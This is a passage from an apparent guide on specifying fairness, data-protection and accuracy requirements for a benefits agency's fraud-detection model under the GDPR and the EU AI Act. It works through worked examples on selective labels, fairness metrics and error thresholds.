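The GDPR's *purpose limitation* rule forbids reusing personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they were collected. Applicants report their rent so that the agency can calculate their payment, and comparing that figure with the lease serves the same purpose. Using it to train a model that scores other people is a further use, which the agency's lawyers have to justify.

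The agency can make this checkable with a register that lists, for each field, the original purpose, the legal basis, the deletion date and separate approvals for training, testing and live use. The pipeline then rejects any field that lacks approval for the current use. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) recommends automatic checks of this kind, because reconstructing such records afterwards takes staff a lot of time and often leaves gaps.

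Engineers tend to keep a field if it improves predictions, but under the GDPR's principle of *data minimisation*, the field must also be necessary and proportionate. Developers should therefore measure how much worse the model gets without each field, and a lawyer should decide whether the difference justifies using the field.

Minimisation also limits the number of people whose records the agency uses. Hanson and colleagues describe a method in which developers repeatedly estimate how performance improves with more data, and stop collecting when the expected gain is too small. The agency's developers might train on 1,000 investigated applications, then 2,000, then 3,000, and stop when another 1,000 raises precision by less than one percentage point at the same recall. They could combine this with *k-anonymisation*, which makes details such as birth dates less exact until each person shares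 their combination of details with at least k − 1 others.

Neither technique proves compliance. Hanson and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the purpose, the stopping threshold and how thoroughly the agency has anonymised the records. Both techniques can damage the model. If only 50 of every 1,000 records come from people who applied on paper, the model may still be learning about them after its overall precision stops improving. If developers replace exact rents with broad bands to protect privacy, the model can no longer detect small differences between the form and the lease.

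### Article 10: relevance, representativeness and errors

Article 10 of the AI Act partly has the opposite effect, because a provider may need more data to meet it. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, data for training and testing a high-risk system must be relevant and sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

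Providers must examine their assumptions about what the data measure. NAV's model relied on the assumption that a long absence means a person needs a meeting. That may be false for some pregnant employees, who can be absent for a long time without needing one. Even perfectly accurate absence records would not correct the assumption.

The benefits agency might turn these duties into the following requirements:

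| Duty | Requirement | Fit criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Developers train only on fields approved for training. | The pipeline rejects a test file that contains one unapproved field. |
| Data minimisation | The model uses no field it can do without. | For every field, the register shows the loss in precision without it and a lawyer's reason for keeping it. |
| Relevance | Records reflect the current form and benefit rules. | No record predates the latest change to either. |
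| Representativeness | The data cover all the main kinds of applicant. | Each listed group's share of the records is at least 80% of its share of last year's applications. |
| Freedom from errors | Labels match what the agency finally established. | A second investigator confirms at least 190 of 200 labels, and every successful appeal has changed the label. |
| Completeness | Developers can tell a blank from a zero. | In 200 sampled records, every blank on the form is marked as blank. |

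Small differences in how such criteria are worded can change which data pass. If each group's share of the data must be within three percentage points of its share of applicants, a group that makes up 2% of applicants could be missing entirely. Requiring at least 80% of its share would prevent this. The criteria for relevance and representativeness may also conflict, for example when a form introduced last year leaves developers with only one year of relevant records. Someone then has to decide which criterion matters more, and the agency should record who decided and why.

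The agency should not assume that a supplier's staff already do these checks. Wang, Irion and colleagues surveyed 185 people who work on machine learning in 24 EU countries, recruiting them from November 2024 through professional contacts and online communities. About two thirds filled in missing values, 54% aligned the data with the project's goals, and only half verified that the data were accurate. Remaining problems included missing values (named by 43%), poor documentation (41%), privacy (37%), incorrect values (33%) and bias (30%). The most common reason for working on data quality was its effect on the model's performance (68%).

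Filling in missing values can itself cause harm. If developers replace a blank household income with the average, they hide that an applicant did not answer a confusing question. The agency has promised not to investigate people over such errors, and it cannot keep that promise if it can no longer tell which answers were blank.

Respondents who worked with legal teams were familiar with 3.8 aspects of personal data regulation on average, compared with 1.9 for the others. The lawyers may have taught them, but managers may also involve lawyers in projects whose staff already know the rules. The sample was not random, almost 30% of respondents came from organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and nobody checked the answers against actual practice. Still, the agency could easily name a lawyer whom developers can ask directly, as Wang, Irion and colleagues suggest.

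### Proxies for gender and nationality

An agency worried about discrimination may want to delete gender and nationality from the data. This stops a model from using those fields directly, but other fields, called *proxies*, can carry much of the same information. Part-time work and career breaks can indicate gender, and a foreign bank account or a translated document can indicate nationality.

Suppose 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 applicants are foreign nationals, and 80% of them submit a translated document, compared with 5% of the 9,000 citizens. That makes 800 foreign nationals and 450 citizens, so 64% of the people with a translated document are foreign nationals. If the model raises the score of every application with such a document, foreign nationals are 16 times as likely as citizens to get the increase, even though the model's data do not include nationality.

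Deleting the translated-document field too might not help, because a model can combine several weaker clues. Deletion could also remove useful information, for instance if translations lead to mistakes in the recorded rent. The specification should therefore ban fields that the law or the agency's policy rules out, and require a written justification for suspected proxies and a test of the model's results for each group. The test requires data on which group each applicant belongs to.

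### Sensitive data for bias testing

The GDPR restricts the use of the most sensitive personal data, which it calls *special categories*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces the list, which covers a person's health, ethnic or racial origin, sex life and sexual orientation, union membership, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, genetic data, and biometric data that identify someone. Gender and nationality are not on the list, so the agency can use them to test for discrimination under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to use data on ethnic origin or disability for this purpose.

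In the NAV project, Datatilsynet also considered that checking a model's results by fields it already uses, such as a person's age or diagnosis, adds little intrusion, whereas adding other information only to look for discrimination requires a new legal assessment. Applicants may also reasonably expect an agency not to collect facts unrelated to their claim.

Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has provided the exception. It lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* sets out six conditions, which apply on top of the GDPR:

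- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
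- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The earlier rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, if the possible bias threatens health, safety or fundamental rights or could lead to illegal discrimination. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council give the example of biased tools that keep certain groups from obtaining public permits. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked during the negotiations for the permitted processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the final agreement restored the "strict necessity" standard.

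The extension allows deployers to test for bias but does not require them to. Equality law may still require it, as it did of South Wales Police.

Because of the ban on sharing, the agency cannot send applicants' ethnic origin to a supplier and ask for a fairness report. Instead, the supplier has to deliver the scores or a working copy of the model, and the agency's own analysts have to compare the scores across ethnic groups. A suitable requirement would be that only two named analysts can open the file containing ethnic origin, that the access log shows nobody else, and that the supplier receives only totals too large to identify anyone.

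The agency could collect the data by asking a random sample of applicants to state their ethnic origin voluntarily, on a form that caseworkers never see. People who distrust the agency may be less likely to answer, so it should report how many declined. Because it must delete the answers afterwards, it may have to ask a new sample when it retrains the model.

### Selective labels

Even with full information about groups, the agency would know the truth only about applications that somebody investigated. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. Past suspicion determined who was investigated, so it also shapes what a model can learn.

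Suppose that foreign nationals and citizens make material errors equally often, in 7% of applications, but caseworkers are more suspicious of foreign nationals:

| | Foreign nationals | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Applications with a material error | 70 | 630 |
| Investigated | 200 | 800 |
| Errors found | 60 | 340 |
| Errors found, as a share of all applications | 6.0% | 3.8% |
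| Errors found, as a share of investigations | 30% | 42.5% |

If developers labelled every uninvestigated application "no error", the model would learn that foreign nationals make errors about 1.6 times as often as citizens. If they trained it only on the 1,000 investigated applications, it would learn that foreign nationals make errors less often than citizens. Both conclusions are false, and a test on records selected in the same way would confirm whichever one the model had learned.

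The problem can grow after launch if the agency investigates only the applications that the model flags, because it then collects new labels only for cases the model already rates as likely to contain errors. Article 10 requires providers to identify gaps in their data and to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, though it does not mention selective labels by name. Any agency that trains a model on past investigations, as Amsterdam did, has to deal with selective labels.

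A specification can demand that:

- developers label uninvestigated applications "unknown" and never "no error"
- each record shows why the agency investigated the application, whether because of a caseworker's suspicion, a tip-off, a flag or a random draw
- investigators check a fixed number of randomly chosen applications every year, whatever their scores
- the supplier reports results on these random checks separately from results on other investigations

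Statisticians can partly correct for selection by giving more weight to investigated applications of kinds that caseworkers seldom referred for investigation. This works only if every kind of application had some chance of being investigated and the records contain whatever made caseworkers suspicious. The second condition fails if, for example, caseworkers reacted to an applicant's manner on the telephone, which the records don't capture.

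Random checks avoid that assumption, but they cost money and burden people. If the agency used 100 of its 1,000 annual investigations for random checks, it would find about seven errors instead of the usual 40, so another 33 people with sound applications would have to answer an investigator's questions. The agency could reduce the burden by asking for a single document and explaining that it chose the person at random. The more precisely it wants to estimate recall, the more checks it needs.

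The random checks should start at least a year before the model starts running, while caseworkers still choose the other cases. Otherwise the agency will have no unbiased record of how well the caseworkers did without the model.

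## Choosing measures for fairness and other legal duties

The agency can use results from random checks to compare how its caseworkers, and later a model, treat different groups of applicants, but it still has to decide which comparison matters. Equality law forbids discrimination but doesn't specify a statistic for measuring it, so engineers use a *proxy metric*, a number used as evidence that the agency is meeting a duty, though it is not the duty itself. There are several proxy metrics for discrimination, and the same decisions can look acceptable on one and alarming on another.

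### Four ways to compare two groups

In the earlier example, caseworkers referred 200 of 1,000 foreign nationals and 800 of 9,000 citizens, although both groups made material errors in 7% of their applications. If a referral counts as a flag, the two groups compare as follows:

| Measure | Formula for each group | Foreign nationals | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | flagged ÷ all applicants | 20% | 8.9% |
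| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all sound applications | 15.1% | 5.5% |
| Precision | correctly flagged ÷ all flagged | 30% | 42.5% |
| Recall | correctly flagged ÷ all applications with an error | 86% | 54% |

Equal flagging rates, which computer scientists call demographic or statistical parity, protect everyone in a group from closer scrutiny than others get, including people who made errors. The legal argument for them comes from the ban on *indirect discrimination*, which in EU law means a neutral-looking rule or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that anyone who chooses this measure assumes that recorded differences between groups do not justify different treatment. The records may be biased,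 or they may be accurate but reflect an injustice that the agency does not want to repeat.

Equal false positive rates protect people whose applications are in order. A lawyer would argue that these people are all in the same situation, so each should have the same chance of avoiding an investigation. This assumes that the agency can establish whose applications were in order. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using this measure for fairness at all. One reason to doubt the measure is that the rate can change even when nobody is treated differently. If the agency starts counting 930 simple renewals from foreign nationals, which no one would ever refer for investigation, the false positive rate for foreign nationals halves, but the same 140 people still face a needless investigation.

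Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be right whichever group a person belongs to, so it mainly protects people the system has already flagged. The agency could argue in court that it requires equally strong grounds before it investigates anyone. A related measure, *calibration*, applies to scores. In each group, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 should have made an error. But a model can meet either standard while one group bears far more of the mistaken investigations.

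Equal recall across groups matters most when being flagged leads to help. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, recommend equal recall for programmes that can reach only some of the people in need, because those people then have the same chance of help whichever group they belong to. For punitive uses, they consider false positives the more likely concern. Flags from the agency's model can be helpful or punitive. Some material errors lead to underpayments, and an applicant who is owed money benefits from being flagged. The agency could therefore compare groups on recall for underpayments and on false positive rates for suspected overpayments.

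The agency needs random checks to estimate false positive rates and recall, so if either measure is required to be equal across groups, the agency must pay for those checks every year.

### Conditional demographic disparity

A gap in flagging rates may have an explanation that has nothing to do with discrimination. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a measure that takes such explanations into account, *conditional demographic disparity*. The agency would take only applicants who share some characteristic R, and calculate two shares:

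D(R) = flagged applicants with R who belong to the protected group ÷ all flagged applicants with R

A(R) = unflagged applicants with R who belong to the protected group ÷ all unflagged applicants with R

The protected group is at a disadvantage among these applicants if D(R) is greater than A(R). Without the condition R, the test is equivalent to comparing flagging rates.

The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Wachter and colleagues reworked the figures for six departments, where women made up 46% of rejected applicants but only 32% of admitted applicants. When they compared applicants within each department and averaged the results, women made up 40% of the rejected and 42% of the admitted. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected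 most applicants of either sex.

The measure protects people who get worse treatment than others in a comparable position, and it fits the legal argument that a court should compare like with like. Much then depends on who decides what makes two people alike. Suppose the agency has 5,000 female and 5,000 male applicants, and its model produces these flags:

| | Women flagged | Men flagged | Flagging rate for both |
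|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time workers | 480 of 3,000 | 160 of 1,000 | 16% |
| Full-time workers | 120 of 2,000 | 240 of 4,000 | 6% |

Overall, the model flags 12% of women and 8% of men. The gap disappears when the agency compares only people with the same working hours. But in *Bilka*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could be discriminating indirectly against women by excluding part-time workers from its pension scheme, because more women than men work part-time. If the company had calculated conditional disparity by working hours, it would have found none. The agency must therefore justify treating part-time work as a reason for suspicion before it uses working hours as the condition R.

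The public body should also write down the conditions before anyone sees results. If analysts try every combination of characteristics, some will show a disparity by chance and others will show none, so analysts could report only the results that suit them. Wachter and colleagues recommend averaging across the categories, unless there was already reason to suspect bias against a particular group.

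### Why the measures can conflict

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the American tool for assessing defendants, was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not reoffend. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims were true, and that the first followed from the second because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

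The proof needs only a little algebra. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. The model correctly flags recall × p × N of them. For each correct flag, there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N sound applications gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

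If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose another benefit has a complicated form, available in one language, and that 3,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply. The model has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.7 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 900 (30%) | 300 (10%) |
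| Errors the model flags | 630 | 210 |
| All flags | 1,050 | 350 |
| Wrong flags | 420 | 140 |
| Sound applications | 2,100 | 2,700 |
| False positive rate | 20% | about 5% |

A careful applicant in group A is almost four times as likely as one in group B to face a needless investigation, even though the model is equally precise for both groups and finds the same share of errors in each.

The formula implies that if base rates differ between groups, a model that finds some errors and makes some wrong flags cannot have equal precision, equal recall and equal false positive rates across those groups. A supplier therefore cannot deliver all three without a perfect model.

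Any two of the three measures can still be equal across the groups. With a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, precision would be 75% in group A and about 44% in group B. With a precision of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% in both, the model would find 17.5% of the errors in group A and 67.5% in group B. The agency may find one of these options easier to defend than the original.

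Improving one measure also doesn't have to make the others worse. If better data raised precision from 0.6 to 0.8 in both groups at the same recall, the false positive rates would fall to 7.5% in group A and 1.9% in group B. Both groups would be better off, and although group A's rate would still be almost four times group B's, the gap would shrink from about 15 percentage points to under six.

The base rates can change too. A form in more languages might bring group A's error rate down to 10%, which would remove the conflict. The conflict may also exist only in records distorted by selective labels. The foreign nationals and citizens in the first example have the same true base rate, so the formula allows the agency to treat them equally on every measure.

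### How much accuracy fairness costs

Many computer scientists have assumed that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Rodolfa and colleagues tested this in four settings: mental health outreach for people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas; housing inspections in San Jose, California; support for students likely to leave school in El Salvador; and an American website where teachers raise money for classroom projects. The first three were projects with public agencies. In each setting, staff could help only a fixed number of people, properties or projects.

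Before correction, the models had large gaps in recall. In Johnson County, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others. The researchers then used past data to set a separate threshold for each group, so that recall would be equal and the total number selected would stay the same. On later data, recall was much more even, and overall precision changed by no more than one percentage point. Precision probably changed so little because the new thresholds only replaced some borderline cases with others that had similar scores.

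This result is compatible with Chouldechova's, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only recall and let the other measures differ between groups. They studied programmes that offer help, so the result may not hold for an agency that wants equal false positive rates in its investigations. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) also reports that separate thresholds removed a gap in recall without reducing precision, but it cites the team's earlier analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

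A much larger study of American property tax, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Counties tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. The study used 26 million sales to test whether more accurate valuations would also be fairer. Giving a simple model more facts about each property significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 of 2,059 counties, and improved both in 907 of those. Adding census data about neighbourhoods to counties' existing valuations significantly changed both in 238 of 1,619 counties, and improved both in 229 of those.

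Smith and colleagues warn that a county whose valuations are already good may have less room to improve both accuracy and fairness. They also measure fairness differently from the agency, by how errors vary with the price of a home. They note that appeals, a common practice, can increase both accuracy and unfairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals mostly lower valuations, so they corrected errors mainly for wealthier people. An agency that relies on appeals to correct its model's mistakes should check which groups use them.

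A more accurate ranking can also widen the gap between groups' selection rates. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) models this for two groups whose average risk differs. An inaccurate score is partly random, so it selects people from both groups at fairly similar rates. A more accurate score reflects the difference in risk more fully, and the effect is strongest when there are few places. If the averages are half a standard deviation apart and the top 10% are selected, the ratio between the groups' selection rates in the model is about 1.2 to 1 with a very noisy score and about 2.4 to 1 with a perfect one. If only the top 1% are selected, a perfect score raises the ratio to almost 4 to 1.

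Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in data on Canadian child welfare and American cancer patients, but they added random noise to existing scores rather than comparing a worse model with a better one. They also measured who was selected without measuring which selections were wrong. In the cancer data, the predicted risk of dying from the disease within five years averaged 42% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, so if scarce treatment goes to the patients at greatest risk, it may be right to select Black patients more often. If the agency limits the gap in flagging rates, it should state how many flags the limit applies to, because the same model could break the limit if a budget cut reduced investigations from 1,000 to 100.

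In theory, enforcing fairness can reduce the total good done by far more than any of these studies found. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that the loss, compared with doing the most good, can be unlimited under some definitions of fairness but is bounded under others, including a variant of equal recall. An agency therefore cannot assume that the loss will be small or large before it has compared models on its own data.

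### The dispute over fixing a number

After choosing a measure, the agency has to decide how large a gap is too large. EU courts give little guidance on this. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women in the British workforce met a condition for claiming unfair dismissal, and the Court of Justice did not think the difference looked considerable. In other cases, it presumed discrimination where women made up 80% or more of the people affected. It may accept a smaller gap as evidence if the gap has lasted many years.

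Wachter and colleagues call this approach *contextual equality* and consider it deliberate and mostly desirable. Judges decide case by case whom to compare, how serious the harm is and what evidence counts. Wachter and colleagues argue that only courts, legislators and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make these decisions, so a developer who writes a legal limit into software takes over a decision that belongs to those institutions. They propose conditional demographic disparity as evidence for a judge and do not set a pass mark for it.

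They also criticise courts for often looking only at whether women made up a large majority of the people a rule harmed. This test works badly for minorities. If the agency referred 500 of its 1,000 foreign nationals and 500 of its 9,000 citizens, foreign nationals would still not be a majority of those referred.

Weerts and colleagues argue that legal compliance cannot be reduced to a metric. They discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration's risk model used Dutch citizenship as an input. The data protection authority found this discriminatory because applicants without Dutch nationality could get higher scores, which made officials more likely to scrutinise their applications. The administration could have used lawful residence, which was relevant to the benefit. The authority considered why the administration needed citizenship as an input and whether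 a less discriminatory one would do. A requirement for equal flagging rates would not have addressed either question.

The agency's lawyers should approve the method of closing a gap as well as the target. EU case law requires that the disadvantaged group get the treatment that the favoured group already has, so the agency must not equalise flagging rates by investigating more citizens for no good reason. Separate thresholds, which worked well for Rodolfa and colleagues, are also legally risky in the EU. Weerts and colleagues compare them to quotas, which the Court of Justice has allowed only if they are flexible.

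There is still a good case for setting a numerical threshold. Without one, a tester cannot tell a supplier that the model has failed, and officials can wait for the results and then choose whichever measure makes the model look best. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Since 1978, American employment guidelines have included the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) built a formal test around that threshold.

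Even such a simple rule can give opposite results, depending on whether it is applied to the people who meet a condition or to those who fail it. In *Seymour-Smith*, women met the condition at 89% of the men's rate, which passes the rule. But 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men failed to meet it, so the men's failure rate was only 73% of the women's, which does not pass. Because being flagged is a burden, the agency should compare the rates at which groups are flagged, not the rates at which they are left alone.

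The agency can respect both sides of the dispute if it uses the number to trigger a review. If the model flags one ethnic group more than 1.25 times as often as another among applicants for the same benefit, the agency might prohibit its use until a lawyer has examined the cause and a senior official has approved a written justification. If the gap is smaller, work can continue, but this does not establish that the model is lawful.

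Group figures can hide discrimination against individuals, as Hanson and colleagues emphasise. Suppose the model flags 400 of 5,000 women and 400 of 5,000 men. It flags 50 of the women because their earnings dropped during maternity leave, and the totals match only because it flags some men for unrelated reasons. The Court of Justice has treated unfavourable treatment because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, for which the law allows almost no justification. Those 50 women would therefore have a strong complaint, even though the flagging rates are equal. To find such cases, someone has to examine which inputs led to individual flags.

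### A five-stage method for several duties

Discrimination is only one of the duties that the agency must turn into measures. Hanson and colleagues propose a method for handling several at once:

1. Lawyers identify the duties that apply and decide how to interpret them. With requirements engineers, they turn the duties into requirements.
2. Lawyers and data scientists list one or more operationalisations for each requirement and choose a metric to judge the result.
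3. Data scientists combine the operationalisations into sets and train a model on each set.
4. The team compares the models on every metric.
5. The team chooses one model and writes a legal justification for it.

The example is a bank that wants to detect money laundering. Its team starts with five requirements:

| Requirement | Operationalisations | How the team judges the result |
|---|---|---|
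| No discrimination | Remove gender from the data, or remove it and also adjust borderline decisions | Conditional demographic disparity by gender |
| Data minimisation | Limit the number of records, or limit it and also k-anonymise them | Share of records used, and whether they are k-anonymised |
| The model should not count as personal data | Do nothing further, or k-anonymise the records | Estimated risk that someone could identify a customer |
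| Supervisors can understand the model | Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, or a random forest, which combines many decision trees | A rating taken from earlier research |
| The bank detects enough laundering | Give known laundering cases more weight in training | Recall |

Two requirements depend on the same choice about k-anonymisation, so the team has three choices with two options each, giving eight possible combinations. The metrics vary in quality because recall comes from a test, while the team only estimates the risk of identification and assumes how easy each kind of model is to understand.

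Hanson and colleagues then show possible results for the eight sets. They describe the example as a toy case, and the results are illustrative values informed by earlier research, not measurements from trained models. Three of the eight are enough to show how the choice works:

| | Set 1 | Set 3 | Set 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Conditional disparity by gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
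| Share of records used | 84% | 70% | 72% |
| K-anonymised | No | Yes | Yes |

The bank chooses Set 3, arguing that recall is almost as high as in Set 1 and that k-anonymisation protects customers' data better. It accepts the gender disparity because it expects some disparity and thinks unmeasured circumstances probably explain part of it.

That argument is weak against Set 7, which has the same precision and k-anonymisation but much less disparity. Its recall is lower, so it would miss 110 of every 1,000 laundering transactions instead of 70. Under EU law, an organisation must use a less discriminatory alternative if it achieves the same aim. The bank might persuade a court that missing 40 more cases per 1,000 would defeat the aim, but it does not address this question in its justification.

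The justification also mistakenly calls Set 3's model a random forest, although the table of sets lists it as logistic regression. It contradicts itself about which of the two is easier to understand. In a real file, an auditor would not know which model the bank had approved. The agency should give each model a fixed identifier and copy its description from the training records.

### Using the method before there are data

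The agency can complete the first two stages without any applicants' data. Its lawyers can interpret the duties, and the team can choose the operationalisations, the metrics and the conditions for comparing groups. It can also complete half of the third stage by listing the possible sets and removing those that conflict with each other or with the law. For example, the bank's method of adjusting borderline decisions normally requires the customer's gender when it makes the decision, and lawyers can judge whether that is acceptable before anyone trains a model.

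The agency could keep these choices in a catalogue of measures, as *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) suggests. Each entry names a quality, a measure and an equation. Somebody other than its writers should check the catalogue, since some of the paper's own entries are flawed. One defines fairness as the ability to operate "in a fair and unbiased manner", which gives a tester nothing to measure. Another calls for improvements if the average time between failures rises above a threshold, although a longer time is better. Each entry in the agency's catalogue should therefore state whether higher or lower values are better and include an example that passes and one that fails.

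The rest of the method needs trained models, but the agency can write the rule for choosing between them in advance. The rule might reject every model below a minimum recall, then select the remaining model with the smallest conditional disparity. In the bank's example, a minimum recall of 0.88 would select Set 7. A minimum of 0.90 would exclude Set 7 and leave Set 1 tied with another set. Neither minimum would select Set 3. Anyone who sets the minimum after seeing the table can therefore decide which model is chosen.

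The rule also has to cover what happens if every model fails. The agency could then collect better data, with its lawyers' approval, or keep its present procedure. But that procedure may fail too, and the agency has to correct its caseworkers' greater suspicion of foreign nationals whether or not it buys a model.

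## Setting error limits before there is a model

In the bank's example, raising the minimum recall from 0.88 to 0.90 changed which model won. The benefits agency has to set several such limits, and it can set them too early or too late. If it demands 90% precision before anyone has trained a model, careful suppliers may not bid, and a careless one may promise a figure that the data in the application forms cannot support. If it waits for the test results and then declares 38% precision acceptable, it is only approving whatever the supplier delivered.

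The agency can avoid both mistakes by basing its limits on things that do not depend on the model: how well caseworkers perform now, how much harm each kind of error causes, how many flags investigators can act on, and the level of performance below which the system would be unlawful or pointless. A model may still fail to meet these limits, in which case the agency should not use it.

### What practitioners say about targets

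One of the four data scientists whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed for their 2019 study said that a project needs a specified evaluation metric to succeed, but that customers don't understand the measures. In ordinary software, customer and developer agree on requirements at the start and inspect the result at the end. Vogelsang and Borg quote a survey from the same year, which concluded that this routine fails for machine learning because nobody can estimate or guarantee the achievable accuracy beforehand.

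Later surveys found much the same. Practitioners surveyed for *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023) named managing customers' expectations and matching requirements to data among their main challenges. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) still describes aligning what a model can do with what people expect of it as difficult, and finds little evidence on which methods help. Some developers are also unfamiliar with quality attributes, the properties a component should be tested for. In a small survey for *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), just over half of the 22 respondents either did not know about them or had only read about them.

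In the Brazilian text classification project, nobody set a numerical target. One participant told Ferreira and colleagues that they had expected "a high hit rate" but that the team had never defined one. Domain experts read a sample and judged the results still very far off, without saying what would be close enough. None of the project's 17 success criteria was written down, and Ferreira and colleagues found no sign that anyone had checked whether the classifier was useful to the people it was meant for. Ferreira worked on the team, so the account is well informed but not independent.

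### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act doesn't set a numerical error limit. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions for use must state its accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. According to the Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

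The Act is stricter about when thresholds are set. Under paragraph 8 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before it goes on the market or into service. An agency acting as provider therefore may not choose the pass mark after seeing the results. But the paragraph doesn't prevent a provider from lowering the threshold after a failure and testing again, so the agency needs its own rule against that. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), similarly advises providers to set minimum levels in advance and document them.

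In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain that "accuracy" in Article 15 means how well a system performs the task it was designed for, not the share of its decisions that were right. They argue that assessing accuracy involves four choices, each requiring a judgement about acceptable harm: which measures to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. They expect the European standard on accuracy, still in preparation, to describe procedures and leave these choices to providers.

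Balancing is where a judgement can most easily disappear from view. Many developers report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (all flags + all errors)

Suppose one model flags 800 applications and finds 400 of the agency's 700 errors, while another flags 400 and finds 293. Both have an F1 score of 0.53. But the first sends 400 people with sound applications to an investigator, while the second sends 107 and misses 107 more errors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that separate figures make such differences visible, but people must weigh one against the other when they set a threshold for each.

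The choice of test data matters just as much. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of skin cancer detection, where one patient may contribute several photographs. If these are split between the training and test data, the test doesn't show how well the model would do on new patients. The benefits agency has the same problem with households that apply every year, so it should keep all of a household's applications in the same set.

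### Present performance, capacity and the floor

If a model must be at least as good as people, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask which people, since matching the best dermatologist is a much higher standard than matching an average one. The standard also depends on the model's role. A system that replaces specialist check-ups should beat the specialists, but a lower standard might be acceptable for one that adds a check where patients had none or only sorts patients by urgency. Some people may want a higher standard for any AI system, because its decisions can be harder to contest.

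The best caseworker's precision is a poor benchmark because luck can inflate it. Suppose the agency's 20 caseworkers each refer 50 applications a year and are all equally good, with a true precision of 40%. In a typical year, the top scorer would still reach about 53% by luck alone. The agency should use the average of all its caseworkers unless the same people rank highest year after year.

Capacity gives a limit that is easier to check. Investigators can handle 1,000 cases a year, and the agency wants to keep 200 of those for random checks of applications the model did not flag, which leaves 800 for flagged applications.

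There are practical and legal reasons for the floor. At a precision of 7%, the agency's base rate, flags would be pointless, because investigators could do as well by drawing names at random. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees liked to report *lift*, which is precision divided by the base rate, because most people do not realise that precision depends on how common the target is. The caseworkers' lift is 40 ÷ 7, or about 5.7. The agency should report both measures, because lift can also mislead. In the earlier example of a clearer form, the caseworkers' lift rises to 7.7 even though their precision falls to 15%.

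The law seldom sets a minimum as a percentage. Article 9 requires that the provider judge the remaining risk acceptable, and the agency's lawyers have to decide the weakest grounds for an investigation that they could defend. They might require that at least 40% of flagged cases contain an error, because below that the model would burden more people for each error found than the caseworkers do now. Some requirements should have no tolerance. If the law forbids the use of a field, the specification should require that the model never receives it, because a limit of "no more than 2% of flags" based on that field would authorise unlawful decisions.

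### The relative cost of errors

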